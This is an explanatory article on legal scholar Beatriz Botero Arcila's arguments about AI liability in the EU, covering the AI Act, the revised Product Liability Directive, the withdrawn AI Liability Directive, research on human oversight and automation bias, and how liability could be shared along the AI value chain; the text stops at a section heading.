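# Beatriz Botero Arcila on AI liability in Europe and its relation to the AI Act

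## Her background and the EU liability proposals of 2022

Beatriz Botero Arcila is a Colombian legal scholar who teaches at Sciences Po in Paris and writes about the governance of data and artificial intelligence (AI). Her main claim about AI is that rules meant to prevent harm, such as the European Union's AI Act, need to be combined with liability law. Liability law can compensate victims when prevention fails, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care.

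Botero Arcila came to AI liability from research on cities and data. She earned a law degree from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá in 2015 and a doctorate in law from Harvard in 2021. In her dissertation she asked how and when cities obtain and manage the data that digital platforms collect, according to Harvard Law School's *Beatriz Botero Arcila*, a profile from her student years. According to ICT4Peace's *Beatriz Botero Arcila*, her cases included Barcelona's data commons, data-sharing agreements between US cities and technology companies, and Sidewalk Toronto, the waterfront district that a sister company of Google wanted to build. She was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society in 2019–2020 and is now a faculty associate there. She is also an assistant professor of law in the digital information economy at Sciences Po, according to *Beatriz Botero Arcila*,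 a profile by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE).

She also co-founded the Edgelands Institute, which studies how digital security and surveillance change life in cities. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the institute's team worked in Cúcuta, Medellín, Geneva, Nairobi and Houston between 2021 and 2026. The center's profile of her lists AI liability as a current focus. The two subjects share a problem, because private companies hold both the platform records a city wants and the information an injured person needs to learn why a machine did what it did.

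### Fault, defects and strict liability

If a gardener runs a lawnmower over a child's foot, the ordinary rule in Europe is fault-based liability. The family has to prove the injury, the gardener's breach of a duty of care (he was looking at his phone, say) and a causal link between the two. If the gardener was careful but the blade guard fell off because of a bad design, product liability lets the family claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone there was careless, though they still have to prove the defect and that it caused the injury. Strict liability requires less proof still. In most EU countries, a car's owner must pay for the injuries it causes even if nobody drove badly, and a legislature could apply the same rule to lawnmower owners.

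Botero Arcila writes in *AI Liability in Europe*, a draft article of September 2023, that the family's case would be harder if the gardener were a robot, because AI systems are opaque, complex and autonomous.

Opacity means that the people affected by an AI system's output rarely know how the system produced it. This is partly due to company secrecy, which a court can overcome by ordering the company to disclose its files. The opacity is also mathematical, because a machine-learning model may weigh tens of thousands of features in a way that matches no human line of reasoning. Even the developers may then learn little from the files.

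She uses "complexity" partly to mean that many firms contribute to one system. One collects the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it, and updates keep changing it after the sale. The person closest to the accident may have made none of the important decisions. Autonomy, finally, means that the system performs a task without anyone having specified every step, so it can do things nobody programmed. For example, a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner offered a recipe for chlorine gas when customers entered a wider range of household items. It is hard to say how much of that a careful company should have foreseen, and therefore whether it was at fault.

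She thinks such claims can succeed, because people choose the training data, design the system and decide where to use it, and courts already deal with complicated industries such as energy and pharmaceuticals. But she argues that proving a claim can cost a victim more than the claim is worth.

### The draft AI Act and the case for adding liability

In late 2022 the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The European Commission's original draft, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), proposed to ban certain practices, impose heavy duties on high-risk AI systems, and require transparency from systems such as those that interact with people. High-risk systems, for instance in hiring or credit scoring, would have to meet requirements on data quality, human oversight, transparency and robustness. Providers would have to report serious incidents to national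 authorities, and the Commission would run a public database of stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's summary. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, whichever was higher, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *The EU's new regulation on artificial intelligence* (2021). The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, keeps this structure and adds duties for AI models.

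The draft AI Act gave victims no right to damages. The European Commission acknowledged in its *AI Liability Directive* (2022) that the Act's checks and penalties serve to prevent damage and do not compensate anyone who suffers it. A company that broke the rules might pay millions in fines, but an applicant wrongly rejected by its software would receive none of the money.

It was not obvious that the EU should fill that gap, because member states already have long-standing and sophisticated liability rules of their own. Wendehorst (2022) made this point in *AI liability in Europe* in September 2022, shortly before the Commission published its proposals. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna, wrote this explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. Botero Arcila's 2023 draft has nearly the same title and quotes the explainer in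 a footnote, so the two are easy to confuse.

Wendehorst nevertheless found five reasons to legislate:

- AI should not leave injured people with less compensation than they would have had before.
- Claims for damages would help to enforce the AI Act, which had no private enforcement of its own.
- A visible safety net could raise public trust in the technology.
- Common rules would spare businesses a patchwork of national ones, some of them needlessly strict.
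- Other countries often copy the EU's rules (the "Brussels effect"), so there is an advantage in legislating early.

In her three scenarios, the strength of the argument about compensation depends on the machine. She saw no gap with self-driving cars, because the owner is strictly liable in most of the EU, insurance is compulsory, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The remaining dispute is over whether owners or manufacturers should pay for the insurance.

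A robot lawnmower or cleaning robot is different. When a human cleaner knocks someone over, the victim can easily show negligence, and the cleaner's employer may have to pay too. Many courts refuse to extend that employer responsibility to machines. If the robot's owner used, monitored and maintained it properly, the owner is not at fault, and the victim has to try to prove that the robot was defective.

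In her last scenario, a bank refuses a customer a loan because its credit-scoring system is flawed, so the customer has to sell a business below its market price. Product liability doesn't cover this loss, since manufacturers are normally liable only for personal injury and property damage. The bank also avoids liability, and can "hide behind the AI" as she puts it, if it bought the system from a recognised company and followed the rules for using it.

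Strict liability, with or without compulsory insurance, was the most far-reaching of the three options she then discussed. But cars, aircraft and railways were mostly under strict liability already, and she wondered whether lawnmowers, cleaning robots and very small drones justified a new regime. Another option was to ease the burden of proof in product claims, for instance by letting courts infer a defect from an obvious malfunction. She doubted that proof was as large a problem as the Commission thought, and questioned whether a judge would demand an analysis of the code from someone whom a robot had knocked over.

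The remaining option was to make fault-based claims easier to prove, for example by requiring the operator to show that it had taken care. This would usefully encourage businesses to comply with the AI Act, but it could be harsh on a private owner who had kept no record of his lawnmower's software updates. A diligent operator would still not have to pay damages.

None of this helps the bank's customer. Wendehorst's answer was to treat the system's mistakes as the bank's, as if a clerk had made them. A Commission expert group that included her had recommended the same in 2019, but the Commission left the idea out of its public consultation.

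### The proposal on defective products

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission published two proposals, choosing the milder options in both. One, *Liability for defective products* (2022), was a revision of the 1985 Product Liability Directive (PLD), and the EU has since adopted the revision in amended form. The proposal would treat software as a product, whether on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It would exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers would remain liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates or machine learning under their control.

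The claimant would still have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. But courts would presume a defect if the manufacturer withheld evidence that it had to disclose, if the product did not comply with mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant had shown that they were likely. The Commission estimated that easing the burden of proof and lifting some limits on claims would raise compensation across the EU by €0.2 million to €43.54 million a year.

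The PLD proposal covered death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It did not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy. The Commission had considered including software that affects fundamental rights but decided that other laws were better suited to it. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on the PLD gives the example of someone who fails a job interview because of discriminatory recruitment software. That person would have to rely on national liability rules, with help from the proposed AI Liability Directive.

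### The AI Liability Directive and its two mechanisms

The other proposal was the AI Liability Directive (AILD), which the Commission later withdrew. It would have covered fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law compensates, including discrimination where national law allows it. Claimants could have used it against providers, deployers (the 2022 text calls them "users") and, within limits, private individuals. It would have changed how claimants could prove a case, through the disclosure of evidence and a presumption about causation, without creating a new right to compensation.

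Disclosure, in Article 3, would have worked like this:

1. The injured person asks the provider or deployer of a particular high-risk AI system for relevant evidence.
2. If the company refuses, the person can go to court, even before suing for damages, with enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible.
3. The court can order the company to hand over what is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. Once a claim is under way, it can also order evidence from a company that is not being sued, but only after the claimant has made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.
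4. If the defendant in a damages claim disobeys the order, the court presumes that it breached the duty of care which the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant can rebut this.

The presumption would apply only if a defendant disobeyed a court order, not if it refused the initial informal request. The Commission limited the whole mechanism to high-risk systems because the AI Act requires only their providers and deployers to keep such records, and the Commission did not want to impose the same record-keeping on others.

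A claim over AI involves two causal links, one between somebody's fault and the system's output, and another between that output and the victim's damage. Article 4 created a presumption for the first link only, and it applied under three conditions. The claimant had to establish a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or rely on the presumption of breach that arose when a defendant defied a court order. It had to be reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the output. The claimant also had to prove that the output, or the system's failure to produce one, caused the damage.

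The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on the AILD mention a delivery-drone operator who ignores the instructions for use. Suppose the instructions limit where the drone may fly, and the operator sends it beyond that area, where it hits a pedestrian. If she proves the breach and that the drone hit her, a court could well find it likely that the breach played a part, since the accident happened outside the permitted area. The court would then presume that it did, and she would not have to explain how the software came to steer the drone into her. The operator could still avoid liability by proving that something else caused the accident. If the operator had only failed to file a form with the authorities, there would be no presumption, because that failure would be unlikely to have influenced the flight.

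The conditions for the presumption varied with the defendant. To use it against the provider of a high-risk system, a claimant had to show a breach of the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of faults. Against a deployer, the claimant could show that the deployer had ignored the instructions, failed to suspend the system when necessary, or fed it irrelevant data. The presumption did not apply to high-risk systems if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. For all other systems, it applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. It applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

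This is a cautious design, and the Commission defended it as such. Consumer organisations, academic institutions and citizens had strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but most businesses that responded thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" and left the question of strict liability to a review five years after member states had written the directive into national law. The proposal also let member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims. This weakened one of Wendehorst's reasons for EU action, since she had thought the directive could protect businesses from stricter national regimes only if it prohibited them.

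Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the package "half-hearted" in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023). He wanted a single regulation, with truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should cause no harm at all, such as autonomous vehicles. He preferred rebuttable presumptions for credit scoring, because even a working system unavoidably harms the people it rejects.

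Wendehorst's example of the bank customer is a fair test of what the AILD would have added. Credit scoring is high-risk, so she could have asked a court for the evidence. If it showed that the provider had trained the system on poor data, she might have had a claim against the provider, provided national law compensated her kind of loss. If the bank had followed the instructions, it would not have been at fault, so the presumption would not have helped her claim against it. If a clerk had made the final decision after reading the system's advice, the AILD would not have applied. The Commission reasoned that a human act is no harder to trace when a machine has only given advice, an assumption that Botero Arcila disputes in her work on human oversight.

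## Why she says the AI Act needs liability law, and the problem of human oversight

Botero Arcila opened her 2023 draft for We Robot, an annual conference on robotics law and policy, by asking who should pay when AI systems cause harm. If a car on autopilot hits someone, should the safety driver or the manufacturer pay? If recruitment software discriminates while a human resources (HR) professional supervises it, should the developer, the company that bought the software, or the HR professional pay?

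She published the article in September 2024 in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*. She kept the main title, *AI liability in Europe*, but added a new subtitle about how liability law complements risk regulation and deals with the problem of human oversight. The first topic is more prominent than in the draft, where she concentrated on the victim's difficulties of proof and left the argument that regulation is not enough mostly to the conclusion. Botero Arcila begins the article's abstract with that argument, gives two reasons for it and adopts a law-and-economics framework. She also adds the HR professional's employer to the list of those who might have to pay.

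One reason is corrective justice, the principle that whoever wrongfully harms someone should repair the harm. In the draft, she describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which shows how little a regulator's fine does for victims. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to flag suspicious benefit claims, and the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million. About 15,000 people received €30,000 each after a parliamentary inquiry, but none of that money came from the fine. She adds that regulators weigh harms collectively and give more weight to harms they can count, so they may accept losses that fall on a few people, often members of minorities.

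The other reason is that regulation alone may not give everyone involved the best incentive to take care. Economists who study liability try to place the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

In an invented example, a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 qualified applicants a year, and each of them loses €2,000. The developer could prevent 80 of these errors by retraining the model on better data, for €30,000 a year. The HR staff who supervise the tool could catch the same 80 by rereading every rejected application, for €120,000 a year. Either precaution would cost less than the €160,000 of harm it prevents, but the developer's is €90,000 cheaper. If courts make only the HR staff or their employer pay for the harm, the developer has little reason to spend the €30,000. The employer could pay the developer to retrain the model, but would first have to find out that the model was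 the problem.

Regulation might lead the developer to prevent only some of the errors. Suppose a safety rule requires only a €10,000 check that prevents 30 of them. A developer that passes the check has obeyed the law, even though spending another €20,000 would spare applicants a further €100,000 in losses. If the developer also had to compensate applicants, preventing these further errors would save it money.

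Her two reasons can point to different liability rules. Suppose the developer has taken every precaution worth taking, and 20 applicants still lose €2,000 each. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, uses a negligence test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this test, a person is at fault for omitting a precaution if it would have cost less than the probability of the damage multiplied by its size. The developer is not at fault by this test, so the applicants get nothing under fault-based liability. Strict liability would compensate them. But Botero Arcila notes that strict liability for producers gives deployers and victims less reason to be careful and might keep useful systems off the market. She did not recommend it as a general rule.

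### Why human supervisors fail

Lawmakers often respond to a risky system by putting a person in charge of it, assuming that people are better with context and unusual cases and machines are better with repetition. In the draft, Botero Arcila argues that the combination rarely has the strengths of both, and that the person then takes the blame.

Justine Hsu was using Tesla's Autopilot in Los Angeles in 2019 when her car swerved into a curb and the airbag fractured her jaw. According to her lawyer, the alert to put her hands on the wheel came less than a second before the impact. In 2023 a jury found that Autopilot had not failed to perform safely, and awarded her nothing. One juror said that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not pilot itself, and blamed the accident on Hsu's distraction.

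Botero Arcila also cites the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who found that American courts tend to hold the human in the loop liable. An expert group advising the European Commission similarly reported that liability law in EU countries tends to assume that the person at the front end is in full control. Companies can make the same assumption. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, although it had omitted from their manuals and training the software that forced the first plane's nose down 26 times in ten minutes. In 2021 Boeing accepted sole liability for the second crash.

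Psychologists have studied why human supervision of automated systems goes wrong. People tend to defer to these systems (automation bias), but they may also reject a reliable one after seeing it make a mistake (algorithm aversion). They also find it hard to concentrate on monitoring for more than 20 to 30 minutes, so a driver may be least ready when they have to take back control of the car. Ben Green, whose work on government algorithms Botero Arcila uses, argues that the job itself is poorly matched to people's abilities, because supervisors have to check predictions that the system makes better than they do.

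In a hiring experiment, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with simulated language models that preferred candidates of certain races. The participants followed the models' recommendations up to 90% of the time, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Without AI, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026). So the human supervisors adopted the system's bias instead of correcting it. The 90% is a maximum, not an average, and nobody's job was at stake.

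People also defer to AI on tasks they find easy. Mayrhofer describes an experiment in which Liel and Zalmanson asked participants to match objects by length. Those who worked alone were right about 98% of the time. When participants were given a wrong answer attributed to an AI system, they adopted it in about 27% of the tasks, compared with 19% when it was attributed to other people. Professional experience does not reliably protect against mistakes either. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which more experienced recruiters performed worse than novices when both had high-quality AI.

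When people do overrule a system, they may add their own bias. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive algorithmic risk scores. In one experiment, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. In Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing, race helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with biased overrides. The review also covers a group of judges who did better than the algorithm.

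Child protection provides the best evidence that oversight can work. In a field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), staff decided which reports about children to investigate, some with an algorithm's help and some without. Without it, they selected Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children. Staff who had the algorithm produced smaller disparities, both than staff without it and than the algorithm would have produced alone. The last comparison is a calculation, since no agency left the decisions to the algorithm.

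Botero Arcila's draft contains a possible explanation. In an earlier study of child welfare, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff could correct a faulty risk score because they had access to the underlying administrative records. The participants in the hiring experiment may have lacked such independent information.

Article 14 of the AI Act reflects some of this research. Providers must design high-risk AI systems, including a suitable interface, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. When Botero Arcila wrote her draft, the European Parliament wanted to require that people oversee the systems effectively. The final Article 14 requires only that people be able to do so, although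 the Act separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Human oversight involves more than catching wrong predictions, because Article 14 also covers fundamental rights, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out. An HR professional who supervises a hiring tool therefore cannot rely on the provider's statistical measure of fairness and has to consider EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context. If the right decision is unclear, it is also hard to prove that automation bias led the supervisor away from it.

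### Two cases under the three laws

To test the EU's proposals, Botero Arcila moved Hsu's accident to a European city and gave the car an imaginary manufacturer, Gauss. She assumed that the AI Act, the PLD and the AILD were all in force as then drafted, and that Gauss had duties equivalent to those for high-risk AI systems. (In reality the Act leaves most such duties for vehicles to separate legislation.)

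The AI Act would give the injured driver no damages, but it would require Gauss to keep technical documentation and show that its system met the human oversight requirements. Under the PLD proposal, the driver would argue that the sudden handover is itself a defect because the public is entitled to expect more than a second's warning. A court could order Gauss to disclose its records, and if they showed a breach of mandatory safety rules, the court would presume that the car was defective. A breach of the AI Act's safety duties can still lead to this presumption under the PLD the EU adopted in 2024, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*.

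The driver's case would be much weaker if Gauss had followed the official technical standards, because these would also influence what the public may expect. If complying with mandatory rules caused the defect, Gauss would have a complete defence. So a standard that allowed too little time for the handover could leave the driver with the loss, which is why Botero Arcila pays so much attention to the people who write standards. If the driver had been distracted, a court could reduce her damages, but probably not to zero.

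The AILD might not have helped the driver at all. It excluded cases in which a person acts on a system's advice, and a court might have applied that exclusion to her because she had formally received control. To show that her control was an illusion, she would have needed Gauss's records on the interface, but to obtain them under the AILD, she would first have had to show that the directive applied. The PLD's own disclosure rule avoids this problem because she has a physical injury. Someone whose only harm was a breach of privacy could not use that rule.

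Her other case involves such a breach and is a real dispute, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in May 2023. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies so it could sell address lists for targeted advertising. It linked one man, who had not consented, to a party he did not want to be associated with, and he claimed €1,000 for feeling upset and exposed. The court held that a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must also prove that the breach caused damage, though the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

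Neither the AI Act nor the PLD proposal would give this man damages, so he would have to rely on the AILD, provided national law compensates his kind of harm. If the system were high-risk and no human assessment came between its output and the harm, he could ask for evidence and perhaps use the presumption of causation. His main problem is proving that he suffered damage, and neither the evidence nor the presumption would help with that.

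Even a successful claim may bring little compensation. Botero Arcila mentions a man who sued Google in Barcelona over links to old information about him. He asked for more than €2.3 million and received €8,000.

Someone whose rights have been violated can often seek an injunction or complain to an authority without proving damage. But the AILD's easier rules of proof would not have applied to those procedures. Botero Arcila calls this a paradox, because the rules would have applied to liability claims, which do require proof of damage.

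A court could also have refused to apply the AILD to the Dutch parents' case. Civil servants reviewed the claims with the highest risk scores by hand, so the court could have treated the system's output as only advice, even though the reviewers did not know why it had flagged a claim. Since the AI Act requires human oversight for every high-risk AI system, this exclusion could have removed many of the cases the Commission had proposed the directive to cover. It also gave developers a reason to make people appear to be in control, even where a more automated design would be safer.

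### Her recommendations and the alternatives

The draft ends with three recommendations:

- Courts should be able to order disclosure about any opaque or complex AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. If there are no adequate records, they should be able to demand an explanation of how the system works, provided the claimant gives a good reason.
- The AILD should cover all human-AI systems, whatever role the person plays.
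- Lawmakers should extend the AILD's help with evidence to other laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the directives against discrimination.

The abstract of the 2024 article does not list recommendations. At least the second recommendation remained relevant until the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, because the proposal still excluded advisory AI.

Her recommendation on disclosure is the hardest to carry out. She says even developers may be unable to explain some models, and she asks for explanations only as far as possible. A court could still learn who chose the data, what tests the developer ran and what it told its customers, and this may be enough to establish fault.

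Hacker shares her objection to the exclusion but wants a more thorough reform. He argues that with two directives, victims may choose the wrong one, because the AILD covers only AI while the PLD covers all software, and some companies advertise ordinary software as AI. The single regulation he proposed would apply the same rules on evidence everywhere, and the Gauss driver would not have had to argue about whether the AILD applied to her. But he concedes that member states are attached to their own liability law and were unlikely to accept such a regulation. Botero Arcila's amendments would have required less of member states but kept two sets of rules.

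Kretschmer, Peukert and colleagues (2023) question the other half of her combination, the regulation. They observe that Western countries have usually let a technology develop before regulating it, with exceptions such as nuclear power and human cloning. They add that since the 1990s digital companies have faced liability only after breaching the law. They would make liability the main instrument for AI as well. The Gauss case suggests a difficulty, since the driver relies on documents and standards that exist because of regulation. Without the AI Act, courts would have to develop the standards one case at a time. Companies might still keep good records if courts held missing records against them, but the first victims would have to sue without those records.

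Mayrhofer, a civil law researcher in Munich, focuses on the business that uses the AI system. The company is easier for a victim to identify than the employee who approved the output, and it usually has more money. Under German law the company pays only if it was itself at fault, and she does not propose strict liability. She therefore uses the experiments to work out what a careful employer should do.

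One of them tested physicians who made diagnoses from radiological data. About 77% were right without AI advice, but only about 55% when the advice was wrong. They seemed to resist bad advice better if they had already made their own assessment, so an employer could have staff write down their opinion before they see the system's. The employer could also provide a second AI system, train staff to question both the system and themselves, and explain why the task matters. The law's demands should depend on the cost of these measures and the danger of a mistake. Translating a drug leaflet justifies more checking than translating a Christmas card. Training can also backfire, since staff who get used to a good system may stop checking it.

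Mayrhofer agrees that the AILD should not have excluded advisory AI. She explains that it is usually easy to show that an employee's act led to the damage, but the Commission missed how hard it is for the victim to show that somebody breached a duty of care and that the damage would not have happened without that breach. She also notes that the AILD's causal presumption, as worded, could have covered an employer's failure to inform its staff properly, because that failure comes before the AI output, but would not have covered the employee's own mistake, which comes after it.

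Her approach would take much of the blame off the HR professional, as Botero Arcila wants, and give the rejected applicant a defendant who can pay. In the invented example, however, the employer would pay, even though its precaution costs four times as much as the developer's. Unless the employer can recover the money from the developer, the developer still has little reason to prevent the errors, although it is best placed to do so.

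## The withdrawn directive and how to divide liability among AI companies

On 11 February 2025 the European Commission listed the AI Liability Directive (AILD) among the proposals it intended to drop. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text and said it would consider a new proposal or another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and made it official on 6 October with a notice in the EU's Official Journal, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

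Lawmakers had barely started negotiating the AILD. They had suspended work on it until the AI Act was finished, and the European Commission sent them an updated text only in July 2024. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee held a hearing twelve days before the Commission's announcement and did not expect to vote until January 2026. But the directive did face opposition in the Parliament. In May 2025 the internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it.

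Supporters of the AILD in Parliament blamed its withdrawal on the technology industry's pressure for simpler rules, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The announcement followed a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's regulation of AI. Cristina Frattone, who describes the episode in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), thinks American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal already had poor prospects.

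Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the directive, called its withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would benefit only big technology companies, ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the same political group, welcomed the withdrawal because she considered the directive flawed and unnecessary, according to ECA Maastricht's *EU drops AI Liability Directive*.

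Both sides said they wanted to avoid differing national rules. Voss warned that without the AILD, companies and victims would face 27 different liability laws. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the AILD would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). They can both be right, because the AILD would have changed how victims prove a claim but left each country to decide what counts as fault or damage, so companies would still have needed legal advice in every country. Frattone concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

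She also suggests that courts could have solved the problem that most concerned Botero Arcila, the exclusion of AI systems that only advise a person. In the *Schufa* case, the EU's Court of Justice had treated a credit score as an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. By similar reasoning, a court could have held that the person advised did not really cause the harm if the system's advice had largely shaped the decision. But a victim would first have had to pay for a lawsuit to settle the question.

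### What victims can use now

Victims are left with national liability law and the revised PLD, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the PLD into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so courts will apply both for years.

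The PLD already divides liability between companies to some extent. According to the European Parliament's summary, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component caused the product's defect and the manufacturer controlled its integration. Suppose Gauss, the imaginary carmaker, bought its driving software from a supplier, and a defect in that software makes the car hand over control too late. The injured driver could claim from either company.

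Like the proposal, the PLD covers only certain kinds of damage, which do not include damage to property used for business. It also keeps a "state-of-the-art" defence, which protects a manufacturer from liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available. Victims normally cannot use the PLD against the bank, insurer or public authority that deployed the system, which for most victims is the only organisation they have dealt with. Civil society groups complained about this limit in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025).

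The bank customer and the rejected job applicant therefore depend on national fault-based law. The AI Act can help them indirectly, because a national court may use the Act's duties to judge what a careful company would have done. Whether they can get the evidence they need is harder to predict. Frattone contrasts a 2014 German ruling that let a credit agency keep its scoring formula secret with a 2020 Dutch ruling against an automated system for investigating welfare fraud.

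### Her three steps

On 1 April 2025, seven weeks after the Commission's announcement, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, a report it had commissioned from Botero Arcila. In a blog post introducing the report, Mozilla added its own criticism that the withdrawal left businesses and consumers with fragmented rules. The report sets out a method for deciding which companies should pay, which can serve as a proposal for filling the gap that the AILD left.

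The method addresses what lawyers call the problem of many hands. When many companies contribute to an AI system, it is "often difficult to know what each actor's responsibilities should be", she writes in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center. Several of them may have made mistakes that together led to the accident. She proposes three steps:

1. Choose the liability regime, for example fault-based, product or strict liability.
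2. Decide how the companies in the value chain should share liability.
3. Decide whether and how to correct the unequal access to information between victims and companies.

Where regulation such as the AI Act already exists, lawmakers should also consider how the liability rules will interact with it.

As a baseline, Botero Arcila proposes that companies along the chain share liability if the victim can show that they were at fault. To make this realistic, she argues, the law should give victims better access to evidence and either ease the burden of proof, so that a court accepts less evidence from the victim, or shift it, so that the company has to prove that it was careful. She would have courts and regulators use product liability or strict liability in some cases. The EU has already done so in one case, by applying product liability to AI that injures people.

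The invented hiring tool can illustrate these steps if two companies develop it instead of one. The first trains a general language model. The second, a software vendor, fine-tunes the model for hiring by training it further on records of past hiring, then sells the resulting tool to an employer. The tool wrongly rejects an applicant, who loses €2,000.

Her loss is financial, so the PLD does not apply and the baseline is fault-based liability. Suppose the vendor never tested the tool for errors and the employer ignored complaints about it, while the company that trained the model did nothing wrong. A court might hold the vendor responsible for three quarters of the loss (€1,500) and the employer for the rest (€500). If each company owes only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant gets €500. Under joint and several liability, she could claim the whole €2,000 from the employer,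 which would then have to try to recover €1,500 from the vendor.

The third step matters most to the applicant, who has only a rejection letter. The vendor has the test records, and the employer has the complaints. Unless a court can order them to hand these over, she probably cannot prove that either was at fault. If the law shifted the burden of proof, the vendor would have to show that it had tested the tool properly.

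The AILD contained limited versions of both remedies. Member states can still adopt them, but a victim's chances will depend on where she lives. Even with good rules, a €2,000 claim will rarely justify a lawsuit that involves three companies' files. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, points out in CEPA's journal *Bandwidth* that claims over discrimination or damaged reputations are usually small and hard to prove, though they matter most politically. He thinks a liability regime that works only for the largest cases is unsound.

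### What AI law can learn from component suppliers

Botero Arcila examines the second step more closely in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), a *Journal of Tort Law* article that shares its main title with the Mozilla report. She starts from existing law on companies that supply raw materials and components to other manufacturers.

In American law, a supplier is liable for the harm a component causes if the component is defective. If the component is sound, the supplier is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective. For example, a company that sells valves is liable if one cracks because of a flaw in the metal. It is not liable merely because a customer puts a sound valve into a badly designed boiler, but it may be if its engineers helped design the boiler and chose a valve that was too weak.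 Under this rule, suppliers do not have to inspect everything their customers build.

A general-purpose AI model resembles the valve, because its developer may sell it to thousands of customers for purposes it did not choose. Botero Arcila divides the life of an AI system into at least three stages, which are programming, fine-tuning and implementation. Different companies may be responsible for each stage, and others may supply components such as labelled data. She then gives five factors for deciding who should be liable. In the hiring example, they might work as follows:

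- Relative expertise: the vendor probably knows more about recruitment than the model's developer, and more about software than the employer.
- The stage at which precautions are most efficient: retraining the model costs the vendor far less than rereading the applications costs the employer.
- The context in which the system is used: a tool that rejects people calls for more care than one that only schedules their interviews.
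- Whether suppliers should foresee particular uses and risks: a developer that advertises its model to recruiters should expect them to use it for recruitment.
- Each company's participation in the harmful outcome: the developer's responsibility grows if its engineers helped the vendor fine-tune the model.

Most of the factors here point to the vendor, but they can conflict. If the bias was already in the original model, its developer might be able to remove it once for every customer, while each vendor would have to do so separately. The developer could then take precautions at the lowest cost, even if it knew nothing about hiring and did not foresee this use. Who pays depends on how much weight a court gives each factor, which companies will find hard to predict when they price their products or buy insurance.

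The comparison with valves also has a technical weakness. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the component parts doctrine depends on being able to separate the component from the larger product after integration. A valve stays the same when it is installed in a boiler, but fine-tuning can change the model itself. An expert could run the original model on the same applications to see whether it makes the same mistakes. That would be useful evidence if the developer had kept the right version, although the original model may not be able to do the vendor's task at all.

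The PLD instead treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. A vendor whose fine-tuning amounts to a substantial modification could not escape liability by describing its tool as someone else's model. But a court would have to decide whether the fine-tuning met that standard.

### One defendant or several

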